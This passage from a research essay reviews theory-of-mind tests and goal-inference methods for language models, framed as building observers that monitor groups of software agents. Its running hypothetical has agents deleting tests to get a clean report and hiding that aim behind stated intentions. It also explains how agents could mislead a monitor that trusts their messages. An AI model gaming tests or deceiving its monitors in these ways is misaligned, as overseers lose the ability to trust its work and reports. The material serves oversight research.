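Kosinski pointed out in reply that Ullman had picked only two of the forty tasks (reproduced in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). But Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied the same kinds of change across Kosinski's stories and got similar results from GPT-4, a stronger model. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original transfer stories. Its accuracy was 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It got none right when the containers were transparent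 or when "on" replaced "in".

An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". GPT-4 did better on the original task but worse on these changed versions, possibly because it had learned the standard plot more thoroughly. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people rarely write stories in which someone looks for an object and simply finds it, so models learn to predict a surprise. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including an irrelevant label.

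### What the failures are evidence of

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it has probably memorised a multiplication table, because someone who knew how to multiply could answer both kinds of question.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which the models went wrong. They took 14 contents stories with transparent containers, added one clue at a time, and ran each version 20 times. GPT-4's accuracy was about 20% without added clues. Writing "see-through" instead of "transparent" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone can see inside. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and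 adding that she looked at it and recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Adding that she recognised what the *label* said raised it only to 27%, so most of the gain to 90% did not come simply from adding a sentence.

Keller and Eisenmann take these results as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A system that has only read about transparent bags may not infer that people can see what is in them. I think the results support this only in part. The clue that stated the physical fact most plainly, that anyone can see inside, didn't help GPT-4 at all. The clue that did help was about what the character recognised, which comes close to giving away the answer. Pi and colleagues say that the step from looking at something to recognising it is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They conclude that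 the models go beyond pattern matching but are less robust than people.

Hu and colleagues distinguish giving the same answers as people from computing them as people do, and they trace much of the disagreement to this difference. The evidence for theory of mind in models mostly concerns the answers, while the evidence against it mostly concerns the computation, so both sides could be right. Altered stories may also test more than theory of mind. With the transparent bag, for example, the model has to work out why the story mentions a misleading label at all. Pi and colleagues note that people were also relatively unsuccessful on the transparent version of the contents task in Strachan and colleagues' study.

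This is a good objection to concluding that a model "has no theory of mind", but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to use the model as an observer. If the model gets a group's goal wrong because it misunderstood who could see what, it doesn't matter much whether the mistake counts as a failure of theory of mind or of general reasoning.

A model's success on these tests is also hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues warn that developers may keep adding new test items to a model's training, so that its scores improve while the underlying computation stays the same. Ullman apologises in a footnote for probably making this worse by publishing his examples. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend following animal researchers, who rule out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, one at a time and build a case from several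 kinds of evidence.

### Looking inside the model

Another kind of evidence comes from a model's internal activity. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, handles stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink. They found that the model tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. It stores the character's and container's tags with the drink. When asked about a character and a container, the model matches their tags to find the right drink.

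To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied internal activity from the model's run on one story into its run on another. The correct answer was "tea" in the first story and "coffee" in the second. When they copied activity from certain layers, the model answered "beer", which had the same position in the second story as "tea" had in the first. The copied activity must have carried a position in the story rather than a word. This would be difficult to explain if the model only associated familiar phrases with familiar answers.

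However, Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly. When one character could watch the other, the story said so outright, which helps the model much more than mentioning a transparent bag does. They also didn't test whether the tags stay stable under changes that shouldn't matter, such as an extra space or a different name. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model has a systematic way of tracking beliefs, but not that the model uses it reliably. Because this mechanism depends on the order of mention, it would be particularly interesting to test on transcripts, where the order of two unrelated messages may be an accident of logging.

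### Newer models

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated Ullman's test on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They used GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Because the models might have seen Ullman's stories in training, de Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each change. They report results for seven of the eight, leaving out the question about the person who moved the object.

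The models now handle most of the changes that involve labels or testimony. Claude got full marks on all of these, and the other models lost marks on a few questions. GPT-5, for instance, got no marks for predicting which way a driver who can't read would turn at a road sign. With reasoning, Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions, compared with four without it.

Two of the old failures persist, both in the transfer story. When the object sat *on* the furniture instead of in it, all four models scored zero. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the others scored zero. De Haan and colleagues think that these stories require a mental picture of the room. It is at least as plausible that the models are repeating the answer to the familiar version. Claude's reasoning on one of the stories calls it "a classic false belief task" and then gives the answer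 to the standard version. The same models mostly answered correctly in a story about a transparent shoe box, which mentions that you can see what is inside.

The wording of the test items may partly explain the zeros. In Ullman's "on" story, John looks around the room, but in the new version the character only walks in, and the story ends by saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could take the question to be about the moment before he notices anything. Each change was tested with only one story, so wording like this can decide the result. All four models also predate 2026, so the zeros don't establish a limit for current systems.

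Larger-scale evidence of the same habit comes from even earlier reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues reproduce 2025 results on a paraphrased set of Sally-Anne stories, in which some characters have false beliefs and others have true ones. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. With high effort, it scored 99.5% and 28.5%. The average was 64% both times, so the extra reasoning made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs but no better at identifying who had them. By contrast, OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs with more effort and stayed above 95% on false ones.

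### From one person's belief to a group's goal

Most of these items consist of a story of a few sentences and a question about what one person believes, with a single right answer. Attributing a goal to a group differs in several ways, some of which probably make it harder.

Most false-belief questions require predicting what a character will think or do from what the character has seen, whereas goal attribution requires inferring a goal from actions. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about a person moving around a home, with separate questions about beliefs and goals. In the text-only version, o1-preview answered 96% of the belief questions correctly but only 51% of the goal questions. The best score on goals among the 14 models and settings was about 60%.

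The narrator of a story can also state that John doesn't know what happened, whereas the reader of a group transcript has to infer who knew what from who sent which message and when. The agents' statements may be false. A six-sentence story also can't test whether a reader correctly uses evidence that accumulates over hundreds of steps.

A model that fails the short questions may still be a competent observer. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to give other agents particular beliefs by planning actions rather than through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of these tasks and outperformed people, although changes of context affected it more. Each task had a matching short question. Failing the question predicted failing the task for some models, but not for GPT-5.

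The altered stories are still relevant to groups, because a joint goal depends on who knows what. With the three software agents, B's proposal to split the tests was evidence of a joint goal because C then deleted exactly its share. But if the log shows that C had lost its connection to the channel an hour before the proposal, the division of labour is a coincidence. A language model that has learned the usual plot, in which one agent proposes and another complies, could miss the lost connection as GPT-4 missed the glass box.

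### A perturbation test for group transcripts

The same method can test a zero-shot reader directly. The experimenter starts with a group transcript, asks the reader for the probability of each candidate goal, makes one small edit and asks again. For the software example, with "repair", "clean report, jointly" and "clean report, separately" among the candidates, suitable edits would include these:

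| Edit | What the attribution should do |
|---|---|
| Give A, B and C new names throughout | Stay the same |
| Swap two messages whose authors hadn't read each other's | Stay the same |
| Change the spacing or layout of the log | Stay the same |
| List the candidate goals in a different order | Stay the same |
| Move B's proposal to after C's deletion | Shift away from a joint goal |
| Add a line showing that C never received the proposal | Shift away from a joint goal |
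| Add a record that the deleted tests covered a feature the company has dropped | Shift towards repair |
| Remove what the agents say about their aims, but keep their actions | Depends on how informative the statements were |

The edits that should change nothing need care. New names must be neutral, because a reader can infer something about an agent's job from a name like "Reviewer". They must also replace the old names in file paths and quoted messages. Two messages are independent only if neither could have influenced the other or anything that happened in between. Adjacent messages in a busy channel often don't meet this condition.

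Removing stated intentions is the most useful edit for agents that might be hiding something, but it has no single correct result, because the planted goal stays the same while the evidence for it changes. Suppose that agents who want a repair would write the messages about fixing the program with probability 0.9 and make the deletions with probability 0.05, while for agents who want a clean report these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. With equal priors, and treating messages and deletions as independent given the goal, the probability of a clean report is 0.87 with the messages and 0.91 after they are removed. A reader whose estimate rises from 20% to 90% when the messages are removed had been accepting the agents' stated intentions as true.

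B's proposal to C states an intention, but it is also how the two agents coordinate, so deleting it removes much of the evidence for a joint goal. The experimenter should therefore remove descriptions of the group's purpose in one version and proposals about who does what in another.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each version of a transcript needs several runs, as in Pi and colleagues' experiment. An edit counts as having an effect only if answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version. Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring would also work well here. The model would pass a transcript only if every neutral edit left its answer unchanged and every other edit moved it in the right direction.

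The experimenter could also run the test on a transcript from real use, but editing a long log without creating contradictions is hard. For example, C might later thank B for a message that C never received in the edited version, which would reasonably confuse the reader.

An explicit inverse planner would pass some of the test automatically. Its formula doesn't include agents' names, so renaming the agents can't affect the posterior unless the names also label something in the model, such as a role. But it could fail other parts of the test. Ying and colleagues' observer always assumes a joint goal, so it would still infer one even when given the information that C never got the message.

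## Experiments with one observed agent: zero-shot reading against explicit inference

An experimenter can run a perturbation test on a reader alone, but comparing the reader with explicit inference requires giving both the same record and scoring their answers the same way. This is easiest with a single agent and a fixed list of possible goals. Gusmão and colleagues used this setup to compare four language models with a conventional goal-recognition algorithm on 1,879 problems in four small artificial worlds.

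The algorithm is symbolic and has no prior, likelihoods or β, so it isn't a Bayesian inverse planner. The direct comparisons with inverse planning come from work on hybrid observers, described below. These comparisons are smaller, and most measure agreement with people, whereas Gusmão and colleagues knew every agent's true goal.

### The four worlds

In Blocks World, an agent stacks lettered blocks into towers, and the observer chooses among about 20 candidate goals. Driverlog is about drivers, trucks and packages, with about seven candidates. Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven, but its plans average 52 actions, compared with 14 or 15 in Blocks World. Campus is a basic check, with two candidates and plans of about five actions.

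The prompt describes each world in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL file lists the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes. To stack block A on block B, for example, the agent must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it.

Each problem shows the observer 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agent's actions, sampled at random from the whole plan and kept in order. At 10%, the observer of a Blocks World problem sees 1.8 actions on average, which may come from the beginning or the end of the plan. The percentages therefore measure how complete the record is, not how early the observer has to decide. The experiment doesn't test the case of someone who sees only the opening actions and wants to stop the plan before it succeeds.

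The prompt also doesn't mention that actions are missing. A record can show the agent picking up two blocks in a row, although the agent can hold only one at a time. A model that assumes the record is complete will treat this sequence as impossible. The landmark algorithm doesn't check whether the actions could follow each other, so the gaps don't cause this problem for it.

### Counting landmarks

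A landmark for a goal is an action that any agent with that goal must take, whatever route it chooses. The algorithm works out approximate landmarks for each goal in advance. It then scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear in the record and picks the goal with the highest score.

Suppose that four blocks, A, B, C and D, are on the table, and there are three candidate goals:

- Goal 1 is A on B with C on top of A. Its landmarks are picking up A, putting A on B, picking up C and putting C on A.
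- Goal 2 is A on B and D on C. Its landmarks are picking up A, putting A on B, picking up D and putting D on C.
- Goal 3 is just A on B. Its landmarks are picking up A and putting A on B.

| Observed actions | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Pick up A, pick up C | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Pick up A, pick up C, put C on A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

After one action the algorithm selects goal 3, because that goal has the shortest list. If the agent rarely makes mistakes and the priors are equal, an inverse planner would assign 40% each to goals 1 and 3, and 20% to goal 2, because an agent with goal 2 could just as well have started with D. The second action, picking up C, is pointless for an agent that only wants A on B, so goal 3 should become very unlikely. The landmark score doesn't penalise pointless actions and leaves goals 1 and 3 tied.

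### Accuracy and precision

An answer counts as correct if the true goal is among those ranked joint first, so an observer can raise its accuracy by naming more goals. Precision penalizes extra goals by scoring a correct answer as 1 divided by the number of goals named, and a wrong answer as 0. The table shows how each observer's results changed between seeing 10% of the actions and seeing all of them.

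| Observer | Accuracy | Precision | Goals named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% → 98.8% | 39.4% → 89.1% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% → 96.9% | 27.6% → 94.2% | 4.9 → 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% → 78.5% | 14.9% → 66.3% | 4.6 → 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% → 44.8% | 16.4% → 32.1% | 4.1 → 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% → 24.5% | 3.0% → 23.9% | 0.1 → 0.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that Gusmão and colleagues ran on their own machine, is the only reader that comes close to the algorithm. It is more accurate than the algorithm on sparse records, but it names many more goals. In Blocks World, with 10% of the plan observed, it named 6.6 of about 20 goals, and its list included the true goal 63% of the time, compared with about 33% for naming that many at random. The algorithm named 1.3 goals and included the true one 44% of the time, compared with about 6% at random. The algorithm was more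 precise until both saw the complete plan.

The results for complete plans are less informative about inference than they seem. By the end of a complete plan, the agent has reached its goal, so an observer can identify that goal by carefully tracking the blocks and picking the goal that matches their final arrangement. This requires hardly any reasoning about what the agent wanted.

GPT-4o was as accurate after seeing 10% of the plan as after seeing all of it. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that it relies on general knowledge of the domain and doesn't integrate what it observes. That seems a little too strong, because GPT-4o named fewer than half as many goals when it saw the whole plan. If it had dropped goals at random, its accuracy would have fallen by more than half. Their description does fit the results in Dock-Worker Robots, where GPT-4o saw the whole plan, named an average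 of 1.9 of about seven possible goals and was correct 25% of the time, about what random naming would achieve. Its perfect accuracy on Campus is also less impressive at 10%, because it named an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals.

It's also unclear what general knowledge could contribute in Blocks World, since A on B is no more natural a goal than B on A. Gusmão and colleagues propose testing this in goal recognition by replacing the names of the actions and objects with meaningless ones, a neutral edit of the kind described earlier, but they haven't run the test. Language models do much worse at planning after such a change.

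Qwen's scores mostly reflect whether it gave a usable answer. In Driverlog, it was correct on 81% of problems when given 70% of the actions and on none when given all of them, and it often returned nothing.

### Why the small model beat GPT-5.4

A much smaller OpenAI model outperformed GPT-5.4, which needs explaining because GPT-5.4 was the company's frontier model at the time of the experiment. Users can often set how much hidden reasoning a model does before it answers. Gusmão and colleagues don't report this setting for any of the models, but they do report how much text each one produced.

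GPT-OSS-20B averaged between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (word fragments) per problem, depending on how much of the plan it saw. GPT-5.4 averaged about 1,200. GPT-4o, which doesn't produce hidden reasoning, averaged about 900, so listing the goals with their scores and an explanation takes roughly that many. If the counts include hidden reasoning, GPT-5.4 probably did very little of it.

The result may therefore come from comparing a model that reasoned at length with one that barely reasoned, in which case it is little evidence about the effect of model size. Length can't be the only factor, because Qwen wrote more than any other model and did worst. Running GPT-5.4 on the same problems with a high reasoning setting would help test this explanation.

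Gusmão and colleagues put the scores before the explanation so that a model would commit to an answer before justifying it. This works for GPT-4o, but not for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before its visible answer. They leave the reverse order for future work. They ran each problem only once and report no error bars, and the complete-plan results for Driverlog and Dock-Worker Robots rest on 28 problems each.

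### Errors in the explanations

The models' written explanations suggest how they went wrong, although an explanation written after the scores may not describe how the model produced them. All the examples come from Blocks World.

GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted the record or its own scores. After one observed action, in which the agent put down block D, it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned D, although several did. In another problem it listed moves involving blocks T, R, A, W and H, then gave a score of 1.0 to a goal that required stacking M on O, which no observed action had touched.

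GPT-5.4 reasoned better but misjudged where the agent was in its plan. In one problem with a complete record, the agent built a tower of three blocks. GPT-5.4 noted that this satisfied every condition of one candidate goal, but chose a goal with a taller tower, reasoning that the agent was probably still building. GPT-OSS-20B made the opposite mistake. It tended to count how many of a goal's conditions held after the observed actions, which works well for complete plans, but on sparse records it sometimes mistook a halfway arrangement for the final one.

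The models also responded differently to records with missing actions. In one problem, the agent seemed to pick up P while still holding A. GPT-5.4 noted this, worked out that P ended up on A, and identified the only goal with that feature. Given a similar gap, GPT-OSS-20B called the record inconsistent and gave all 21 goals the same score, which the accuracy rule counts as correct because the true goal is among them. Qwen once replied that the sequence was impossible and stopped there.

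### Overconfidence on sparse evidence

The overconfidence that Gusmão and colleagues found on sparse records doesn't always lower a model's score. In one problem, GPT-4o chose one of several goals that fitted equally well. The choice happened to be right, so the answer got full marks for accuracy and precision. In another problem, GPT-5.4 used two actions to narrow the list to four goals, including the true one. It then chose a different goal because the second action happened to satisfy one of that goal's conditions.

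These examples seem to conflict with the averages, which show the models naming three to four times as many goals as the algorithm on sparse records. Part of the explanation may be that a model sometimes names one goal and sometimes all of them. The number of goals named is also a poor measure of confidence. In one problem, GPT-OSS-20B gave its top goal a probability of 8.6% and every other goal 5.7% or less. The scoring counts this as a single firm answer, although the model put 91% of its probability on other goals.

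Gusmão and colleagues collected a probability for every goal but report results only for the top-ranked ones, so the models' calibration remains unknown. GPT-OSS-20B's probabilities are probably poorly calibrated. In one explanation, it divided each goal's share of satisfied conditions by the sum of all the goals' shares, which gave a goal with all its conditions satisfied only 11%. A model that does this can be good at picking the most likely goal while its probabilities are nearly useless to an overseer, since an alert set to trigger when "sabotage" passes 50% would never go off.

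### Translating the story into code

Language models and planners can also be combined. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) wrote 18 short stories about a game show in which a player called Alice heads for a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In some stories, the trophies are behind locked doors and Alice has to collect keys. Given the same instructions, people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated how likely she was to be pursuing each trophy.

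The NIPE system uses GPT-3.5 only to translate each sentence into code that describes the course, the rules or Alice's moves. A program then generates a map that fits the description, a planner finds the most efficient route to each trophy, and Bayes' rule turns the results into a probability that each trophy is Alice's goal. These probabilities correlated with the average human ratings at 0.927. When the language models were asked for the goal directly, the correlation was 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could therefore translate well enough for NIPE to match human ratings closely, even though it was very poor at inferring goals itself.

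The direct prompts did worst when the rules were unusual. In stories where a key opened only doors of a *different* colour, GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's correlation was negative, as if it were matching keys to doors of the same colour. Both models also had trouble inferring goals from efficient movement. In one story, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice, the bronze is five steps south, and Alice walks four steps south. People inferred that she wanted the bronze because she had walked past the silver, and NIPE gave the same answer, but both language models rated the silver more likely.

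The comparison was somewhat uneven. For the translation, GPT-3.5 saw two or three worked examples from similar stories, and the researchers had built the map generator for this game. The direct prompts had no examples and didn't ask the models to reason step by step.

### Asking for likelihoods

NIPE needs a planner that is given the rules. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) replaces the planner with a language model. Its system, LAIP, prompts the model to list hypotheses about what a person likes and, for each one, to estimate how likely the person would be to take each available action if it were true. A program then multiplies these estimates by the priors, as Bayes' rule requires. The model only has to predict behaviour from a preference, and the program infers the preference from the observed behaviour.

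In the first test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant until a Japanese one comes into view, finds it closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP gave this ranking, one of 20 hypotheses, a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, the model inside LAIP, gave it 1.2% when prompted directly, less than the 5% it would get from an even split. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP's probability for the same ranking fell to 0.3%.

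A second test used ten routes and several language models. There were no human ratings, so Gelpí and colleagues compared the language models' probabilities with those of an explicit Bayesian model that was given the layout. The table gives the correlations for six of the language models.

| Language model | Asked directly | Supplies likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule itself | Supplies likelihoods, program applies Bayes' rule |
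|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The hybrid has the model consider each hypothesis separately, then uses a program to combine the likelihoods. The table shows the effect of each step. For GPT-4o, the whole gain comes from the first, and it can do the arithmetic itself. GPT-3.5 supplies usable likelihoods but can't combine them, so it needs the program. Telling the models to think step by step, without this structure, helped little. GPT-4o reached 0.26, and none of the others got above 0.04.

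Gelpí and colleagues report that LAIP helps smaller models more. This is true of the arithmetic, but the full gain over direct prompting does not clearly follow the same pattern. Correlation rose by 0.84 for the larger LLaMA model, 0.66 for the smaller one, and 0.72 for GPT-4o.

These correlations measure resemblance to an inverse planner, which favors LAIP because it works on the same principle as the reference model. A reader with different but reasonable assumptions would score lower. But such a difference in assumptions can't easily explain the direct prompts' near-zero correlations, which mean that their answers were almost unrelated to the reference model's.

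MMToM-QA, the benchmark about a person searching for objects in an apartment, has 300 questions about the person's goals, each with a known answer. GPT-4 answered 34.0% correctly when asked directly and 67.5% as part of LAIP, while people answered 74.0% correctly. Nearly all of the improvement came from three of the four question types. On the fourth, where the person has a false belief, GPT-4 scored 42.7% alone and 46.6% as part of LAIP.

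The last experiment shows most clearly why it matters what else the person could have done. An observer tries to infer a colleague's favourite food from four lunches. The colleague picks Thai food once, and her other meals are explained by circumstances such as illness or being in a small town with only fast food. Asked directly, GPT-4o put 62% of its probability on comfort food, cheap meals or home cooking. It put 5% on Thai and Indian food, two of the colleague's actual preferences, compared with 37% under LAIP. If fast food is the only option, she is about equally likely to eat it whatever she prefers, so the meal barely changes the posterior. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o appears to have counted meals instead. This was a single scenario, but an observer of software agents could easily make the same mistake if it doesn't notice that an agent had only one way to proceed.

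### Writing the whole model

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system that leaves less for researchers to write by hand than NIPE did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a light model from Google, reads the instructions and pictures of a scene and writes code for the rules of the world, the agent's possible goals and beliefs, and the cost of each action. An inverse planner then runs on that code.

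The tests use picture sequences from psychology experiments. A student looks for a food truck but can't see all the trucks, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and a player looks for gems behind locked doors. The table gives correlations with human judgments. In the fourth column, Gemini wrote the same kind of code as in LIRAS but then answered the question directly, without Bayesian inference.

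| Judgment | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | Code without inference | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Student's desires | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Value of packages | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gem, one key per door | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gem, two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
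| Gem, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gem, keys of another colour | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |

The fourth column is the clearest evidence in these papers for what explicit inference adds. Gemini did little better with a full symbolic description of the scene than with the pictures, so misreading the images, which would matter less for an observer of text transcripts, was not its only problem.

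The gem mazes also serve as a perturbation test, because Ying and colleagues showed the same pictures under different rules. In one maze, the player turns towards a key on the right. If each key opens only one door, this suggests the player wants gem B, since a player going for another gem would have taken a closer key first. If keys are reusable, the key on the right also opens the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS followed people's ratings under both rules. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did the opposite, rating A and B as similar under the first rule and favouring B under the second.

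*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot that builds a block structure with a person, each seeing only their own side of the target. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, predicted what the person would do under each of four possible targets and compared these predictions with what the person did. The resulting scores served as likelihoods in a Bayesian update. The average probability of the true target rose after each of two updates. Teams needed 5.2 steps with this method and 6.4 without it, and average trust ratings were 84.9 and 81.1 respectively.

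Only five people took part, so either difference could be chance. The experiment also can't show whether the Bayesian structure helped, because the version without the module made no explicit estimate of the person's target. The relevant comparison would have been to ask GPT-5.4 nano directly which of the four targets the person had.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

In the LIRAS experiments, o3 closed much of the gap between GPT-4o and LIRAS. Averaged over the eight rows above and a ninth task with two cooperating players, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.14 for GPT-4o, 0.63 for o3 and 0.77 for LIRAS. In four of the nine, o3 was slightly ahead of LIRAS or within 0.01 of it. There is little room for improvement in the gem mazes, where two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at only 0.73 to 0.80. On most of those tasks, o3 already agreed with people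 about as well as people agreed among themselves.

LIRAS kept a large lead on the tasks involving food trucks, package values and reusable keys. The food truck task requires inferring beliefs and desires at the same time, and the reusable key task has a rule that changes what a familiar-looking action means. Both features are common in groups of software agents.

The results on MMToM-QA are similar. In the results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, o1-preview, a reasoning model, scores 51% on the goal questions, compared with GPT-4's 34%. That is still below the 67.5% that LAIP reached with the older GPT-4, although the two figures come from different studies.

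Reasoning before answering may matter more than the model's age or size. It distinguishes o3 from GPT-4o and is the most likely reason GPT-OSS-20B outperformed GPT-5.4. But a stronger model can also improve a hybrid observer. LIRAS ran on a lighter model than o3, and LAIP was tested only on models up to GPT-4o, so the reported gaps come from comparing newer readers with hybrids that use weaker models. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, the most advanced one in any of these comparisons. On problems this small, a current model with plenty of time to reason might match explicit inference.

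### From one agent to several

Every list of candidate goals in Gusmão and colleagues' experiment included the true one. An observer of a group must also be able to conclude that the group has no joint goal, and these results can't show whether a language model would do so when it should. Models that settle on one goal after a single action may be quick to mistake coincidence for a joint plan.

Reading each agent separately isn't enough to infer a group's goals either. If a model identified each of three agents' goals correctly 78.5% of the time, as GPT-5.4 did with complete plans, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 48% of the time. Even three correct answers wouldn't show whether the agents were coordinating.

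The hybrid methods also need more computation as the number of hypotheses grows. LAIP calls the language model once per hypothesis at every step, which is fine for 20 hypotheses. The three agents and four goals considered earlier would need 116 calls per step, and ten agents would need about 305 million. A zero-shot reader needs one call, however many hypotheses there are, but it may not consider them all.

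Group transcripts could also be easier in one respect, because the agents may say what they are doing. In most of these experiments the observer saw only actions, and language models have probably learned much more from people discussing their plans than from lists of block moves. A language model that does badly on Blocks World might do well on such transcripts, as long as the agents are telling the truth.

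## Experiments with several observed agents

When agents can talk to each other, an observer has to decide how much weight to give messages compared with actions. Ying and colleagues' observer infers which of four gems a human and a robot are trying to fetch by assigning likelihoods to both messages and actions.

### Combining actions with instructions

For each gem, the observer multiplies three probabilities:

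P(gem | instruction, actions) ∝ P(gem) × P(instruction | plan for gem) × P(actions | plan for gem)

The prior, P(gem), is one quarter. The last term comes from applying a planner and the exponential choice rule to the moves of both the human and the robot.

To compute the middle term, a program first runs the best joint plan for the gem and picks out the steps that the human would have to ask for, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. It then gives GPT-3 those steps, along with seven examples of steps paired with requests, and reads off the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the human's actual sentence. The program also assumes that the human makes a request 95% of the time if the plan requires help and 5% of the time if it doesn't.

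In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The other three gems are behind a red door and a blue door, with the red gem nearer the red door and the yellow and blue gems nearer the blue one. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-3 gives this sentence a probability of 0.02 if the plan includes unlocking the blue door and 0.0002 if it doesn't. The likelihood of the instruction is then 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for the yellow and blue gems, 0.00019 for red and 0.00001 for green. Even 0.019 is small because a request can be phrased in many ways, but only the ratios matter. The yellow and blue gems then each have a probability of almost 50%. If the human's next steps have a probability of 0.6 under the plan for blue and 0.2 under the plan for yellow, the probability of blue rises to about 75%.

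Ying and colleagues tested the observer on 20 action sequences and compared it with 120 people, half of whom never saw the instructions. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true gem.

| Observer | Before any move | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian observer, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
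| Bayesian observer, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helps most at the start. By the end, the team has nearly reached the gem, and its actions are enough to infer its goal. The correlation between the people's probabilities and the observer's was 0.965 when both had the instructions and fell to 0.87 when only the people had them.

The researchers wrote all the instructions in this experiment to fit the true goal, so they were sincere. The formula has no term for a speaker who wants to mislead. If the human had asked for the blue door to keep the robot busy while going for the green gem, the invented numbers above would make the request 1,900 times more probable if the goal were the blue gem than if it were the green one. The human's moves would have to favour green by the same factor before the observer rated the two gems equally likely. Software agents could easily fool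 an observer that trusted their messages this much.

### Helping, hindering and lying

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents can lie. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions between two simulated people in a household. Part of each interaction appears in a video and part in text, so an observer has to combine the two.

In one example, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica tells him to try the bedroom cabinet. He looks there and finds no magazine. Jessica may have lied, or she may have been trying to help and made a mistake. The question includes the condition that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, which rules out a mistake. The possible answers are that she is helping Kevin, hindering him, or indifferent to his goals, and the correct answer is that she is hindering him.

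A third of the questions are of this kind. Another third ask where someone believes an object is, and the rest ask what one person believes the other wants. Since several combinations of belief and motive can explain the same behaviour, each question specifies two of these three things and asks about the third. This gives each question a clear answer but also removes much of the difficulty. For example, "If B knew that the deleted tests covered a feature still in use, was it trying to repair the program?" is far easier to answer than the same question without the "if" clause, which a real transcript doesn't provide.

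People answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. The best directly prompted model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%, and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. Guessing would score about 33%. On the questions about helping and hindering, no directly prompted model scored above 46%. Shi and colleagues found that the models often couldn't tell deliberate hindrance from a failed attempt to help.

Their own system, LIMP, asks a language model for likelihoods instead of an answer. It works in four steps:

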